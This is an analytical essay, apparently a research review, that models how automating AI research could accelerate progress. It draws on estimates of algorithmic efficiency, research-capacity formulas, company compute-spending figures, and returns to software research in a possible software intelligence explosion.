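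Developers can also reduce the compute a model needs to run by using more compute to train it. They train a small model for longer than would otherwise make sense, or have it learn from a larger model's answers. Tadepalli cites an estimate that ten to a hundred times as much training compute can cut the running compute by a factor of ten. The company gets more AI workers per chip, but it has shifted some of the compute to training and may not have discovered anything new. That part of the gain is unlikely to continue if training compute stops growing.

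Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and removed the effect of better hardware. Their method is the closest fit for the workforce calculation, but it rests on few models over about a year and a half. Their central estimate is 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. With chip capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, that range alone allows the workforce to grow anywhere from fivefold to 22-fold a year. If hardware improved by 49% a year over the period instead of the 30% they assumed, their central estimate drops to about 2.8-fold.

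The lowest estimate in the table, 1.1, comes from the retraining experiments in which nearly all the historical gain depended on training at large scale. A company with a huge cluster still gets the full gain, so 1.1 is too low for recent progress at the leading companies. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the running estimate and divides the rest equally among three training estimates, including the 1.1, which yields 2.5-fold a year. Combined with the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in chips, that would make the workforce grow about sixfold a year. Sixfold seems a more defensible central figure than tenfold, although the evidence hardly distinguishes between them.

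### Efficiency in running and efficiency in training

Forethought estimates that training efficiency and running efficiency each double about every six months. Using one number for both is questionable because Forethought chose it as a midpoint between an eight-month doubling time for training and a doubling time of about four months based on the cost of running models. The training figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and the running figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

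Image recognition offers a more direct comparison. OpenAI found that the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months. The computation needed to train one fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, a doubling every 16 months. The two rates are reassuringly close, though these systems were much smaller than today's language models and didn't write long chains of reasoning.

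Even when training and running efficiency improve at the same rate, they affect the feedback loop differently. Better training efficiency lets the next model do more tasks, while better running efficiency increases the number of copies that can run. Some techniques improve running efficiency but don't help with training on existing text. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises a system's total output by 1.6 to 2 times.

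More efficient training can also let developers run more copies of a model on the same compute, though the gain in copies is smaller than the gain in training. Suppose a new method reaches the same performance with a quarter of the training compute. Developers usually scale a model and its training text together, so they could train a model half as large on half as much text. Each token would then take half as much compute to generate, so a fourfold gain in training would double the number of copies they could run.

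They could also keep the model large and make it more capable. OpenAI has done both. Forethought describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a cheaper version of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 as a more capable successor. Companies tend to prefer the more capable model for their own work. The number of AI researchers may therefore grow more slowly than it would at fixed quality, or even fall for a while when a much larger model arrives.

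### What a headcount leaves out

Ten copies of an AI researcher working at normal speed get less research done than one copy working ten times as fast. Many research problems have steps that depend on the results of earlier ones, so extra copies cannot start the later steps early. Parallel workers also duplicate each other's work. If λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make progress only 3.2 times as fast. Researchers who all think ten times as fast make progress ten times as fast, if they do not have to wait for experiments.

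The leading AI models mostly write 30 to 60 tokens a second, and by Epoch AI's conversion, 50 tokens a second is about six times the speed of human thought. A company can make each copy of a model faster by running fewer copies on each machine. When Artificial Analysis tests one model at 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second, each system serves fewer agents at the higher speeds. Running more copies on a machine slows each one but raises total output, up to a limit. In Epoch AI's theoretical model of a rack of 72 chips, total output grows until about 870 users share the rack, and beyond that each new user only slows down the others. With 25,000 tokens of input, the limit is 130 users.

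It is harder to make up for lower quality with greater quantity. Few people who have run a laboratory would believe that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, but Tadepalli notes that the standard growth model implies they could. Quantity can more plausibly replace quality within a single well-defined task, because a company can run a cheap model a hundred times and keep the best answer. This works only if the company can tell which answer is best, and for much real work it can't. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two strongest on its own capabilities index, on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

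Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If human reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time and err independently, three of them will all miss it less than 1% of the time. If the reviewers are copies of one model and the misses come from a gap in its training, three copies, or even 3,000, will still all miss the flaw 20% of the time. METR's repeated tests of GPT-5 suggest that such gaps are common. More copies could have helped on the tasks where its results varied, but would mostly have repeated the failure on the tasks it always failed.

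A company can reduce the problem by mixing models from different developers, or by giving copies different instructions and information. Mixing models helps less when they have learned from much the same text. Copies of one model do have a large advantage over a human workforce, because training can pass on what one copy has learned to all the others. Epoch AI suggests that millions of digital workers could pick up missing skills very quickly in this way. A single update could then fix a gap that every copy shares, provided someone has noticed it.

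## Why a larger automated share and more AI researchers need each other

More AI researchers add little while people still have to do half of the research. A model that can do nearly all of the research also adds little if the company can run only a few copies of it. Tadepalli combines the two limits in a formula for research capacity, which is how much research a company gets done when it puts its people and its AI workers wherever they add most:

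$$R=\left(\alpha\left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{p}+(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{p}\right)^{1/p},\qquad p=1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, α is the automated share of research tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *X* is effective running compute, the AI labour a company gets from its chips and software, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same work. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, so too little effort on some tasks limits total research output.

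AI workers spread out evenly over the tasks they can do, so each of those tasks gets *X*/α of effort. People spread out evenly over the rest, so each of those gets *L*/(1−α). Capacity is an average of these two levels, weighted by each group's share of the tasks, but with extra weight on the lower level. The closer σ is to zero, the more the lower level determines capacity.

*X* can rise even if no more copies are running. Tadepalli treats an AI that does a task extremely well as equivalent to one that does it adequately at a lower cost. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would therefore count as a larger workforce on that task.

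### A worked example

Suppose a company has one unit of human labour and ten units of AI labour, and AI can do half of the research tasks. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, capacity is 4.3, compared with 1 if the same people worked without AI. The other rows show what happens if the company gets ten times as many AI workers, a model that can do 80% of the tasks, or both:

| AI labour *X* | Automated share α | Effort on each automated task | Effort on each human task | Capacity | Gain from 1% more AI labour |
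|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 4.3 | 0.19% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 2 | 5.5 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 5 | 9.9 | 0.69% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 125 | 5 | 32.5 | 0.34% |

If AI can still do only half of the tasks, ten times as many AI workers raise capacity by just 28%, because the extra workers all go to the automated tasks while human effort on the others stays the same. No number of AI workers would raise capacity above 5.9. At the starting point, one more person would add as much capacity as 44 more units of AI labour, even though a person and a unit of AI labour do equal amounts of work on an automated task. Economists call this the Baumol effect. When some tasks become far more productive, the slow ones take up a growing share of the total cost and eventually determine how fast overall output grows.

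A larger share with the same workforce does better in this example. Capacity rises to 9.9, because people can concentrate on a fifth of the tasks instead of half. But the AI workers are spread across more tasks, so effort on each automated task falls from 20 to 12.5, and any further increase in the share lowers it again.

Adding 90 units of AI labour raises capacity by 1.2 when AI can do half of the tasks and by 22.6 when it can do 80%. Adding the labour and raising the share from half to 80% together bring capacity to 32.5, which is 7.6 times the starting level, although the two separate gains multiply to only about 3. Training compute raises the share and running compute supplies the AI workers, so each makes the other more valuable.

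### Where a larger share stops helping

With ten units of AI labour, the thinning reaches its end at a share of 91%. Automated tasks and human tasks then each get an effort of 11. If a new model could do 95% of the tasks, spreading the AI workers over all of them would leave each with less effort than the human tasks get. Some people would then do more good by going back to tasks that AI can also do. Effort evens out at 11 everywhere, and capacity is simply *L* + *X*. The turning point is

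$$\alpha^{*}=\frac{X}{L+X}$$

which is the AI workers' fraction of all labour. Beyond it, a larger share adds nothing until the workforce grows.

This matters most when AI labour is scarce. For example, a new model might be able to do 80% of the tasks but reason at such length that running it on all the company's chips supplies the work of only 100 researchers. If the company employs 1,000 people, the turning point is at 9%, and AI raises capacity by at most 10%, no matter how many more tasks the model can do.

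A bigger training run can also both raise the automated share and shrink the AI workforce. In the worked example, the model that can do 80% of the tasks might need ten times as much compute for the same work. A company that switched to it completely would have one unit of AI labour instead of ten, and its capacity would fall from 4.3 to 2. If the company instead kept the old model on the tasks it can handle and used the new one only for the rest, its capacity would be about 4.9, half of what it would be if the new model needed no more compute than the old one.

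How much the share and the workforce need each other depends on σ, which nobody has measured for the tasks inside an AI company. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation across the whole economy. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily capital replaces labour in entire economies, which is a long way from AI research. Tadepalli's full range runs from 0 to 0.83, and the example changes a good deal within it:

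| σ | Starting capacity | Ten times the AI labour | Share raised to 0.8 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.61 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 32.5 |
| 0.83 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 54 |

If the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is zero, progress depends only on the tasks that get the least effort. The company then already has more AI workers than it can use, and adding more would help only after the automated share passed 91%. At an elasticity of 0.83, tasks replace each other well enough that adding AI workers helps slightly more than raising the automated share, but the two changes still reinforce each other strongly.

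Whether the automated share or the number of AI researchers limits research first depends on how fast each grows. Suppose the company in the example keeps the same staff for a year while its AI workforce grows sixfold and the time horizon of its models doubles every 131 days, roughly the recent rates. With Tadepalli's central tail index, people's share of the tasks falls from 50% to 4%. Capacity is then almost 60, close to the maximum of 61 possible with this much labour, so the company mainly needs more AI workers. With the lowest tail index in the range, people still do 18% of the tasks, which limits capacity to about 30. The second outcome deserves at least as much weight, since the central index is probably too high.

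### Dividing the chips

The same chips can train models, run experiments, run AI researchers or serve customers, so using more for one purpose leaves fewer for the others. The division is efficient when the last chip adds the same value in every use. If one more rack of chips would achieve more by running AI researchers than by enlarging the training run, the company gains by moving a rack, and it should keep moving racks until the difference disappears. The total value of a use doesn't affect this choice, so an extra rack may do more good elsewhere even though the company can't do without its training run.

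Cunningham and colleagues derive a budgeting rule from this. When a company gets its research at the lowest cost, each input's share of spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. The rule assumes that doubling every input doubles research effort. Suppose 1% more experiment compute raises research effort by 0.3%, and 1% more AI labour raises it by 0.1%. The company should then spend three times as much on experiment compute as on AI labour. At that point, 1% more experiment compute also costs three times as much as 1% more AI labour, so an extra dollar buys the same amount of research either way.

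In the worked example, with ten times as much AI labour as human labour, 1% more AI labour adds 0.19% to capacity when AI can do half of the tasks and 0.69% when it can do 80%. If the company divides a budget between staff and AI researchers, it should therefore spend 19% on AI researchers in the first case and 69% in the second. With 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, those shares fall to 5% and 34%. AI researchers should therefore get a larger share of the budget when they can do more tasks and a smaller share when they are more abundant.

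The balance between training and running shifts as well. If ten times as much effective training compute makes the time horizon five times as long, as the trend since 2023 implies, Tadepalli's central tail index gives the following gains in capacity, starting from ten units of AI labour:

| Automated share | 10% more training compute | 10% more running compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.8% |
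| 0.8 | 2.8% | 6.7% |

By the budget rule, the company should spend about eight times as much on training as on running AI researchers when the automated share is 0.5, but only about half as much when it is 0.8. If better software then multiplied the AI workforce by ten, the company should again spend more on training, about four times as much as on running.

These ratios are rough. A company benefits from a training run for as long as it uses the resulting AI, while the compute to run that AI costs money every day. Tadepalli's model also omits training and experiment compute, and Tadepalli leaves to future research the question of how best to divide compute among all its uses.

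More AI researchers produce more ideas to test, and the tests need chips too. How many they need depends partly on whether careful thought can replace some of the tests. Serving customers adds no research today but earns money for more chips later. A company that expects its research to speed up soon has a reason to move chips from customers to research, but it may need the revenue from those customers to pay for its next data centre.

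AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects how a leading company will divide its chips as it automates research. The projected split is 35% for experiments, 20% for generating synthetic training data, about 20% each for training runs and outside customers, and only 5–10% for running the AI researchers. That small share for AI researchers makes sense if AI labour becomes abundant and experiments remain scarce. Tadepalli's formula doesn't include experiments, so we can't use it to support or rule out such a split.

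### How companies divide their chips now

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of this went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Serving users cost roughly another $2 billion. If OpenAI divided its compute well, the last dollar it spent on final runs was worth as much as the last dollar it spent on other research, even though it spent about nine times as much on other research.

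The estimate is indirect because the totals come from press reports about investor documents that relied on projections for the last quarter of the year. The documents spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. Assuming three would change the results little, with total spending at $6 billion and the share for final runs at about 8%.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of each final run. The most expensive was GPT-4.5's, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. A run with 60,000 chips for 120 days, at $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $350 million, or most of the $500 million total. The figure for serving users probably understates the cost of all customer use, because it leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

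Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs made up 22.6% of the $141 million spent by MiniMax and 12.3% of the $216 million spent by Z.ai. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

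Companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has already worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the cost of training the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, although its research spending still includes whatever it spent on developing them.

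All these percentages are shares of spending, not of operations. Final runs keep chips busy, but chips used for experiments often sit idle between jobs or while someone looks for a bug. If chips do twice as many operations per hour in final runs as in other research, final runs that get 10% of the spending perform about 18% of the operations.

Newer figures separate compute for research from compute for serving customers, but they don't break down the research compute. Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, so customers accounted for about 40% of the total. In the first half of 2026 alone, Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most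 of its compute goes to R&D*. The customers' share seems to have shrunk even though demand for Anthropic's models was growing rapidly. A company would shift spending toward research if AI had made its research compute more valuable, but it might also do so because investors were willing to pay for more research.

The 10% figure for OpenAI may also be out of date. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold from one numbered GPT model to the next, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total compute budget has grown a lot. Epoch AI puts its planned spending on compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, 1% of which would pay for all the final runs in the 2024 estimate.

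No public data show how much compute any company uses to run AI researchers. The closest evidence is OpenAI's statement in July 2026, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not say what the share was. It must have started at 1% or less, because a share cannot exceed 100%, but by July it could have been 1% or 50%.

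The increase is still informative because, by the budget rule, a company that raises an input's share of spending 100-fold believes that the input's elasticity has risen by about as much. OpenAI could be mistaken, and a share that grows 100-fold from almost nothing may still be small. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calculations that AI labour's share of research spending is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

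Even a published figure would need careful definitions. When an AI agent launches a small training run to test its own idea, one company might count all the chips as experiment compute, while another might count some as AI labour. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at tasks, is also hard to classify because much of its compute goes to running the model. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend over time on running AI for research. With consistent definitions, outsiders could use those figures to estimate how strongly research responds to more AI labour.

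## Software research when the stock of chips is fixed

Research can speed up even if a company never gets another chip, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who can then improve the software further. If this loop keeps accelerating without more chips, it is called a software intelligence explosion. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, so acceleration is more likely than it would be from the software loop alone.

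Forethought's 2025 report, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes 50% more papers than the last, it takes three quarters as long, and an infinite series of doublings would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed grows less than twofold each time, because the number of researchers doubles.

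### When doublings get shorter

The law of idea production gives the same threshold. With AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the growth rate of software efficiency *A* is proportional to *A* to the power λ − β. Since r is λ/β, the exponent can be rewritten as

$$\lambda-\beta=\lambda\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Whether r is above or below 1 therefore determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, while λ determines how strongly.

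The table uses a λ of 0.6 and a first doubling that takes one month. Forethought roughly estimates a doubling every month or two just after full automation. Effective training compute has recently grown about 16-fold a year, or four doublings, so 12 software doublings equal three years of progress at that pace and 40 equal ten years.

| r | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 12 doublings | Time for 40 doublings | Time for endless doublings |
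|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | 23 months | 48 years | No end |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 8 months | 14 months | 15 months |
| 2 | 0.3 | 19% shorter | 4.9 months | 5.3 months | 5.3 months |

An r of 0.8 does not meet the condition, but it still produces three years of progress in under two years. Progress can therefore be fast at first even if it later slows.

In the equations, software efficiency becomes infinite after 15 months at an r of 1.2 and after 5.3 months at an r of 2. But at 1.2 progress accelerates gradually, becoming ten times as fast only after software efficiency has doubled 33 times, a ten-billion-fold gain. If software could improve only a millionfold, it would reach that limit after 11 months, with progress just four times as fast as at the start. At an r of 2, progress becomes ten times as fast after a gain of about 2,000-fold.

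Some limit must exist, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much however good the software is. Forethought points out that r must fall to zero at that limit, since more research would bring no progress. It sees no reason for the limit to lie just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. Training that AI will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, so there should be room for more efficient learning.

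Ord compares the equations to a model of exponential population growth, which describes the early years well but fails once crowding sets in. A model of AI progress could likewise stay accurate through an enormous gain and fail only near the end.

It is also less certain that growth would reach infinity at a finite date than that it would accelerate. Ord shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, successive doublings might take a month, half a month, a third of a month, a quarter and so on, but the total time would still grow without bound. Reaching infinity at a finite date also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, which the time needed for training and experiments may prevent.

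### More researchers or better ones

The threshold for r is 1 if doubling software efficiency doubles research input, which is true of running efficiency. But most published estimates of r measure training efficiency, and a fourfold gain in training efficiency only about doubles the number of copies of an equally capable model. Research input then grows with the square root of *A*, the exponent becomes λ/2 − β, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2.

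A company would more likely use the gain to train a more capable model, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that research input still doubles, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If one outstanding researcher can find what any number of mediocre ones would miss, better models could more than double research input, and research might accelerate even with an r below 1. An estimate of 1.2 based on training data therefore supports acceleration less strongly than it seems to, and an estimate of 0.8 doesn't rule it out.

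### Estimates from past software progress

If research input and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates for long enough, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied more elaborate statistics to Stockfish, a chess program updated frequently since 2013. They measured how much less computation newer versions need to match the play of older ones, counting a gain of 99 Elo points, the unit of chess strength, as a doubling of efficiency. Their method allows for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted neural networks. They estimated r at 0.83, and Tadepalli calculates a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from the reported standard error.

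Chess is very different from training language models. Similar analyses that Forethought cites found values of 1.1 for linear programming (an optimisation method), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for language models by using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. The central estimate is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The same method gives 1.26 for image recognition, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, the interval is 0.38 to 2.71.

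A count of papers on language misses ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer to later ones. This technique owes much to work on image recognition. If those fields grew more slowly than language research, a broader count would give a higher r.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research input directly at OpenAI. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, and spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold. They weighted compute by its share of research spending, roughly two thirds, so total input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency improved about threefold a year, which implies an r of 0.96. This method leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on, so the true r could be higher.

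Eth and Davidson's best guess for r in the Forethought report is much higher, from 1 to 4. They start from the evidence on image recognition and other fields, then make two adjustments of up to a factor of two each. The first is for techniques that improve a model after its main training run or make it run faster, and the second is for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss. The first adjustment is large. Gains from these techniques multiply gains from training efficiency, so the two growth rates add, and the techniques would have to improve as fast as training efficiency itself to double r.

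The report also estimates r for algorithms in general at 4, by dividing a 28% annual improvement by 7% annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. It advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) chose a lower central value of 1.2, again based on image recognition, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

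| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition, number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | None |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
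| Forethought | Several fields, while compute grows | None | 1–4 |
| Forethought | Several fields, adjusted for fixed chips | None | 0.5–2 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Three of the sources use evidence from image recognition, so the estimates' rough agreement is less reassuring than agreement among independent studies would be.

Erdil and colleagues found a further problem when they used the data from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* to study productivity in the US economy. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data were worth about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. They could estimate the ratio r fairly well if they assumed that λ was positive, but the data couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that more researchers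 brought no more progress.

### How fast and how far

Even if r were known precisely, the speed of the acceleration would be uncertain, because it also depends on λ. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three AI fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values and a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

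A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. That is hard to believe, because people working in parallel tend to duplicate each other's efforts. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months instead of 17, and would require software to improve a millionfold instead of about 360-fold. However, the calculation starts from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, so it leaves out the initial jump in speed that full automation would probably bring.

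Davidson and Houlden simulated many runs with different assumptions about r and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. In the middle case in the table of doubling times, three years of progress take 8 months and ten years take 14 months, which fits this forecast.

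Their estimate of the limits is speculative. Davidson interviewed people about how AI software could become more efficient than the human brain and how large the gains might be, then had others review the results. In a later discussion of the paper, Davidson agreed that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. If the range were wider in both directions, an early stop would also be more likely, and at an r near 1.2 it would prevent most of the acceleration.

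### When people still do some of the research

The condition on r applies once AI does all the research. Tadepalli derives two conditions for a period in which people still do some of it, though a shrinking share. Both compare a kind of software progress with the growth of research labour:

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R},\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

The efficiency returns, *r*_E, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. We can estimate them by dividing *g*_ν, the growth rate of efficiency on tasks AI can already do, by *g*_R, the growth rate of research labour. Efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year by Tadepalli's pooled estimate, and staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r*_E is 1.07.

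The capability returns, *r*_C, are the number of times the ceiling on research capacity doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The tasks still left to humans set this ceiling, which was 5.9 in the earlier example where AI could do half of the tasks.

Tadepalli multiplies the growth rate of the time horizon, *g*_h, by the fraction of that growth that comes from software, *s*, and by the tail index, *k*, to get the rate at which better software shrinks the human share of tasks. Dividing that rate by 1 − σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, gives the growth rate of the ceiling. The central estimate is 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling 11-fold and cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5.

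Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns exceed 1, because in the long run the lower of the two sets the pace.

The capability returns of 3.45 appear to meet the condition comfortably, but they depend heavily on the tail index. They fall to 1.4 if the tail index is 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range. GDPval implies a tail index of 0.34 when tasks are weighted by their hours, which would lower the returns to 0.9, and the condition would fail. An elasticity of substitution of zero would by itself reduce the returns to about 1.35.

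Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each of the six inputs at random from its range. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The median of the lower return was 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold.

The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because different but equally reasonable ranges would change it. The data are also too noisy for a precise probability, and they describe past AI development under different conditions.

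Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, which is a more robust result. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Different measures of efficiency lead to opposite conclusions. Tadepalli's preferred estimate for running models, 3.2-fold a year, would by itself give efficiency returns of 1.36. The cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, which would give returns of about 2.5 after adjusting for better chips, although better software doesn't explain all of the remaining fall. Counting only the historical training gains that don't depend on scale would give returns of 0.1.

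### Evidence from years when compute was growing

All the estimates for AI come from years when research staff and compute grew together, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from the extra experiments that more compute made possible. The effects of staff and compute are hard to separate using historical data, as are λ and β.

Ho and Whitfill estimate how much this could matter by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute, and inferring from spending that compute accounts for two thirds of research input. Under these assumptions, if experiment compute stops growing, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 26%, and the r for the software loop falls to a third of the original estimate. It drops from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models, from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition, and from 0.96 to 0.32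 for OpenAI. They report intervals for language models and image recognition, and only the one for language models still extends above 1, to 1.07.

Tadepalli's efficiency returns have the same weakness, because they compare software progress with the growth of staff alone. Measuring research input by OpenAI's combined growth in staff and compute would lower them from 1.07 to 0.80, even before the division by three. A smaller problem is timing, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and the main efficiency figures in April 2024. The ratio of growth rates equals r only once both rates are steady, so if software progress was still speeding up in response to the surge in hiring, the estimate is too low.

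More compute also changes which ideas are useful. Forethought suggests that each new scale of hardware may have given researchers new, easy improvements that nobody had needed before. Chan and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. With a fixed stock of chips, the supply of easy improvements would run out, and ideas would get harder to find faster than they have so far.

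Better software could offset much of this by reducing the compute that experiments need. If each doubling of software efficiency halved that compute, the number of possible experiments would grow as fast as the AI workforce, and Ho and Whitfill's division by three would no longer apply. Forethought makes a more moderate correction, halving its best guess for r from a range of 1–4 to 0.5–2. That seems reasonable if these savings make up for much of the missing compute. If they make up for little of it, r for a fixed stock of chips is probably below 1.

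More historical data of the same kind would not settle this, because compute and labour have never varied independently as the industry has grown. Ho and Whitfill propose varying compute independently by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much software progress each group makes.

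## Limits from experiments, coordination and waiting time

A hundred times as many AI researchers will not make progress a hundred times as fast if they all need the same chips for experiments, repeat each other's work, or wait months for the next model to finish training. Any of these limits could stop the software loop from accelerating even if r is above 1.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

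In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiment compute. They collected yearly figures on staff, wages, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two of the companies were founded late in that period, so there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

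Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade. A company that can easily use compute in place of people should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly have changed the mix. If companies keep their costs as low as possible, the relationship is

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{c}+\text{constant}$$

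Here *K* is research compute, *H* is staff, *w* is the wage, *c* is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. The estimated σ was 2.58, so when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. An elasticity that high would let a large AI workforce make up for a shortage of experiment compute.

In their second model, Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and that compute matters only because it lets them run these experiments. They count the experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. Training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with researchers. Whitfill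 and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution at −0.10 with this model. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. Adding training compute to the regression lowered the estimated elasticity from 2.58 to about zero, which counts against the first model, because under that model the elasticity should not have changed. The first model's estimate also depends on how compute is priced. With a different pricing method it is 0.89, below the threshold of 1, although Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results.

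The second model has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the regression. The estimated elasticity then depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices after controlling for training compute. It can come out near zero because hiring followed the growth of training runs, regardless of how well researchers could have managed with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

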